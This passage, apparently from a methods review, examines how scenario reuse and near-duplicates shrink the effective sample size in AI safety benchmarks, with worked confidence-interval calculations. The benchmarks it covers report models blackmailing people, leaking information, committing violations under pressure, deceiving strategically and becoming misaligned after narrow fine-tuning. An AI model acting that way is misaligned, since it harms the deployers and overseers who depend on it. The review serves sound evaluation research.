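| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 8 | 26 | 0.20 | 60 |

The median ρ is 0.60. Each value comes from about 40 pairs and could easily be off by 0.15 or more, so the order of the models in the middle of the table means little. With only two versions per scenario, the effective sample is still more than half the nominal one. But if someone wrote 50 versions of each of these 40 scenarios and ρ stayed at 0.6, the 2,000 cases would be equivalent to about 66 independent ones.

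The benchmark's design affects how far this estimate applies to generated variants. The two versions differ in the pressure they put on the agent, which should lower their agreement. Li and colleagues also ran every model at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness between runs and should raise agreement.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. Li and colleagues calculate the upper bound on its violation rate from the 40 scenarios, which gives 8.8%. Treating the 80 runs as independent would have given 4.5%. The 8.8% is higher than the 7.2% calculated earlier for 40 clean templates because Li and colleagues use a two-sided interval.

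Comparisons between models are also based on whole scenarios. The intervals for Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B overlap, but the paired difference is 19.1 points, with an interval of 5.2 to 32.9. Li and colleagues also compared nine older models with their successors, and for seven pairs the interval for the change in violation rate included zero. One of the seven was Gemini Pro, whose newer version had a rate 11.8 points lower than its predecessor's. With 40 scenarios, a change of that size can still be due to chance.

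Grouping scenarios by appearance can put quite different tests together. In two scenarios that a reader would probably call near-duplicates, the agent checks whether experimental data meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant.

Li and colleagues limit their claims to comparisons between models on the same scenarios, checks of new versions against old ones, and the effect of the two kinds of instruction. They say the benchmark can't estimate how often incidents occur in deployment.

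### A large suite without a count of templates

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as sycophancy and strategic deception. Some scenarios came from Bloom's early stages and some from Petri, and the rest were written by hand from documented incidents and red-teaming experience. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as passing the scenario. Pass rates ranged from 42.8% to 90.0%.

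People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios for realism, difficulty and fit with the behavior's definition, but not for similarity to other scenarios. Petrova and Burden don't say how many base scenarios or templates the 904 contain. Some of the 37 behaviors seem close, such as "privacy" and "privacy protection," or "autonomy" and "appropriate autonomy," so scenarios listed under different behaviors could share a template.

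The pass rates are reported without confidence intervals. The two highest, 90.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, differ by about one scenario. The binomial interval for Sonnet 4.5 is 88.0% to 92.0%. If the suite consisted of groups of five variants with a ρ of 0.6, the median from ODCV-Bench, the interval would be 86.4% to 93.6%.

Petrova and Burden report that 216 of the 276 pairs of models differ significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons. They don't state whether the tests treat scenarios, behaviors or something else as independent. Since every model faced the same scenarios, paired tests would cancel part of any dependence. The largest gaps between models would remain significant under almost any correction, but gaps between middle-ranked models might not.

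When they analyzed how the behaviors relate to each other, they found that a single underlying factor explained 60.2% of the variance in behavior scores, which means that a model that does well on one behavior tends to do well on the others. This factor describes differences between models, so the analysis doesn't measure ρ. A suite can have a strong factor of this kind even if, for any single model, the results of its scenarios are independent.

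Petrova and Burden have released the scenarios and the individual scores, so readers can check whether the scenarios depend on one another. Each scenario has a category, such as "credential pressure" for one of the sycophancy scenarios. A researcher could group the scenarios by behavior and category, read a sample to see whether scenarios in the same group share a plot, and compute clustered standard errors for all 24 models without rerunning them.

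### Families of cases

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models protect people from rental scams. It uses 20 scenario families, each with its own property, organization and application process. Each family appears in five structural conditions (one legitimate and four kinds of fraud), and each condition is written in three styles, from openly suspicious to professional, for a total of 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 cases.

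A reader could mistake several larger numbers for the sample size. Five models each judged 300 cases, for 1,500 evaluations. Each model judged every case twice, once turn by turn and once as a complete transcript, which brings the total to 3,000. In the turn-by-turn version, the models gave 7,430 responses. All of these come from the same 20 families, and adding a sixth model wouldn't add a family.

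Xu and colleagues resample whole families to estimate uncertainty, and they don't present their results as a guarantee of behavior in deployment. Counting families instead of cases makes a large difference when a study finds no failures. No model explicitly went along with an unsafe request. For one model on the 240 scam cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate of doing so would be 1.2% if the cases were independent, but it is 13.9% based on the 20 families.

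How the misses are spread over the families could matter for the other results too. The most protective model intervened in 96.3% of the scam cases and missed nine. If the nine misses were spread evenly over the families, the binomial standard error of 1.2 points would be about right. If all nine were in one family, the standard error would be 3.7 points.

The design is better suited to comparisons between conditions, because every family appears in all of them. But all 300 cases concern online housing. Xu and colleagues added a small test with job offers to see whether their fraud classification also works there.

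### Thousands of answers to a few questions

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers usually measure it by asking a short list of questions many times, so a study can have far more answers than questions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats the question as the unit and reports results for both units when they differ. In the main test, a fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, based on 2,100 answers to 83 questions from three training runs. The published interval is 21.3% to 34.6%, about 3.5 times as wide as the 25.8% to 29.6% that the binomial formula would give. The 2,100 answers are therefore equivalent to about 175 independent ones.

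One measurement uses 75 questions to test how the first step of training changes the model's preference for misaligned answers. Nadaf notes that counting rows of data instead of questions would inflate its effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Even counting each question as one case can overstate the number of independent cases. Eight questions have become a standard test for emergent misalignment. When Nadaf collected 400 answers to them from each of several models, three questions never produced a misaligned answer, and one dominated the results for every model. Nadaf concludes that the set is effectively smaller than eight questions.

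The choice of questions also changes the misalignment rate. Nadaf reports that in the original experiments, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a list of 48 questions fixed in advance. Nadaf therefore names the question set with every rate and doesn't compare rates from different sets.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for near-duplicates among the test questions in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave models harmful advice either as examples of the assistant's own answers or as documents to consult. Models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions far more often when the advice appeared as examples. On the full set of 64 questions, the gap was 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for extreme sports advice.

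They then removed every question close to the topics of the harmful advice, which left 35. Some of these were rewordings of each other, so they grouped similar questions into 16 equally weighted families. The gaps were 27.5 and 30.0 points when each question counted as one case, and 27.9 and 27.0 points when each family did. Both intervals still excluded zero.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the whole experiment with ten different sets of harmful examples, because the choice of examples could have affected the result. The gap was positive for all ten, ranging from 11 to 44 points. If the format made no difference, all ten gaps would have the same sign about once in 512 times. Their bootstrap resamples questions and sets of examples together. This is the most thorough treatment of near-duplicates among these studies, but it applies to a difference between two conditions, where much of the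 dependence cancels.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is an influential study that runs a few scenarios many times. Gupta and colleagues describe it as a small number of simulated corporate scenarios that test whether models blackmail people, leak information or take other harmful actions when their goals conflict with those of their deployers. Suppose that a model blackmails someone in 90 of 100 runs of one such scenario. A 95% confidence interval of 84% to 96% is correct for its blackmail rate in that scenario, but the 100 runs count as only one case for estimating its rate in corporate settings generally.

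Later studies can also reuse earlier scenarios. The blackmail transcript in Bloom's self-preservation seed comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, and the two examples for the sabotage suites come from SHADE-Arena. Bloom's standard instructions tell the generator not to fixate on such examples, but the new scenarios probably still resemble them. If two studies both find blackmail, they are weaker evidence when one is based on the other's scenario than when they are unrelated.

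### What readers can recompute

The studies differ widely in what they report:

| Study | Results per model | Scenarios, questions or families | Unit behind the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (Bloom benchmarks) | 300 per behavior | Number of base scenarios not stated in the post | Suite (three) |
| Li and colleagues (ODCV-Bench) | About 80 | 40 scenarios | Scenario |
| Petrova and Burden | 904 | 904 scenarios, number of templates not stated | Not stated |
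| Xu and colleagues (rental scams) | 300 in each of two formats | 20 families | Family |
| Nadaf (main test) | 2,100 | 83 questions | Question |
| Liu and colleagues (strict set) | 35 questions with each of ten example sets | 16 families | Family and example set |

Researchers who planned their groups in advance generally count them and use them for the error bars. The two suites with scenarios from Bloom have no published count of templates, although near-duplicates are most likely in those suites. Developers' safety reports are usually less informative because, as Kaur found, they hardly ever state how strongly their results depend on one another.

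Readers can often fill part of the gap with a short calculation:

1. Divide the width of the published 95% interval by 3.92 to get the standard error.
2. Divide p(1 − p) by the square of the standard error. The result is the effective sample size.
3. Compare it with the number of results.

For Grok 4.20 on ODCV-Bench, the interval is 27.5 points wide, so the standard error is 7.0 points and the effective sample size is about 47, compared with 78 runs. This agrees with the 48 calculated from the pairs. If the calculation returns the number of results, the report almost certainly treats every result as independent. This is useful when a report doesn't name its unit, but the interval then contains no information about ρ, which can only be estimated from the individual results.
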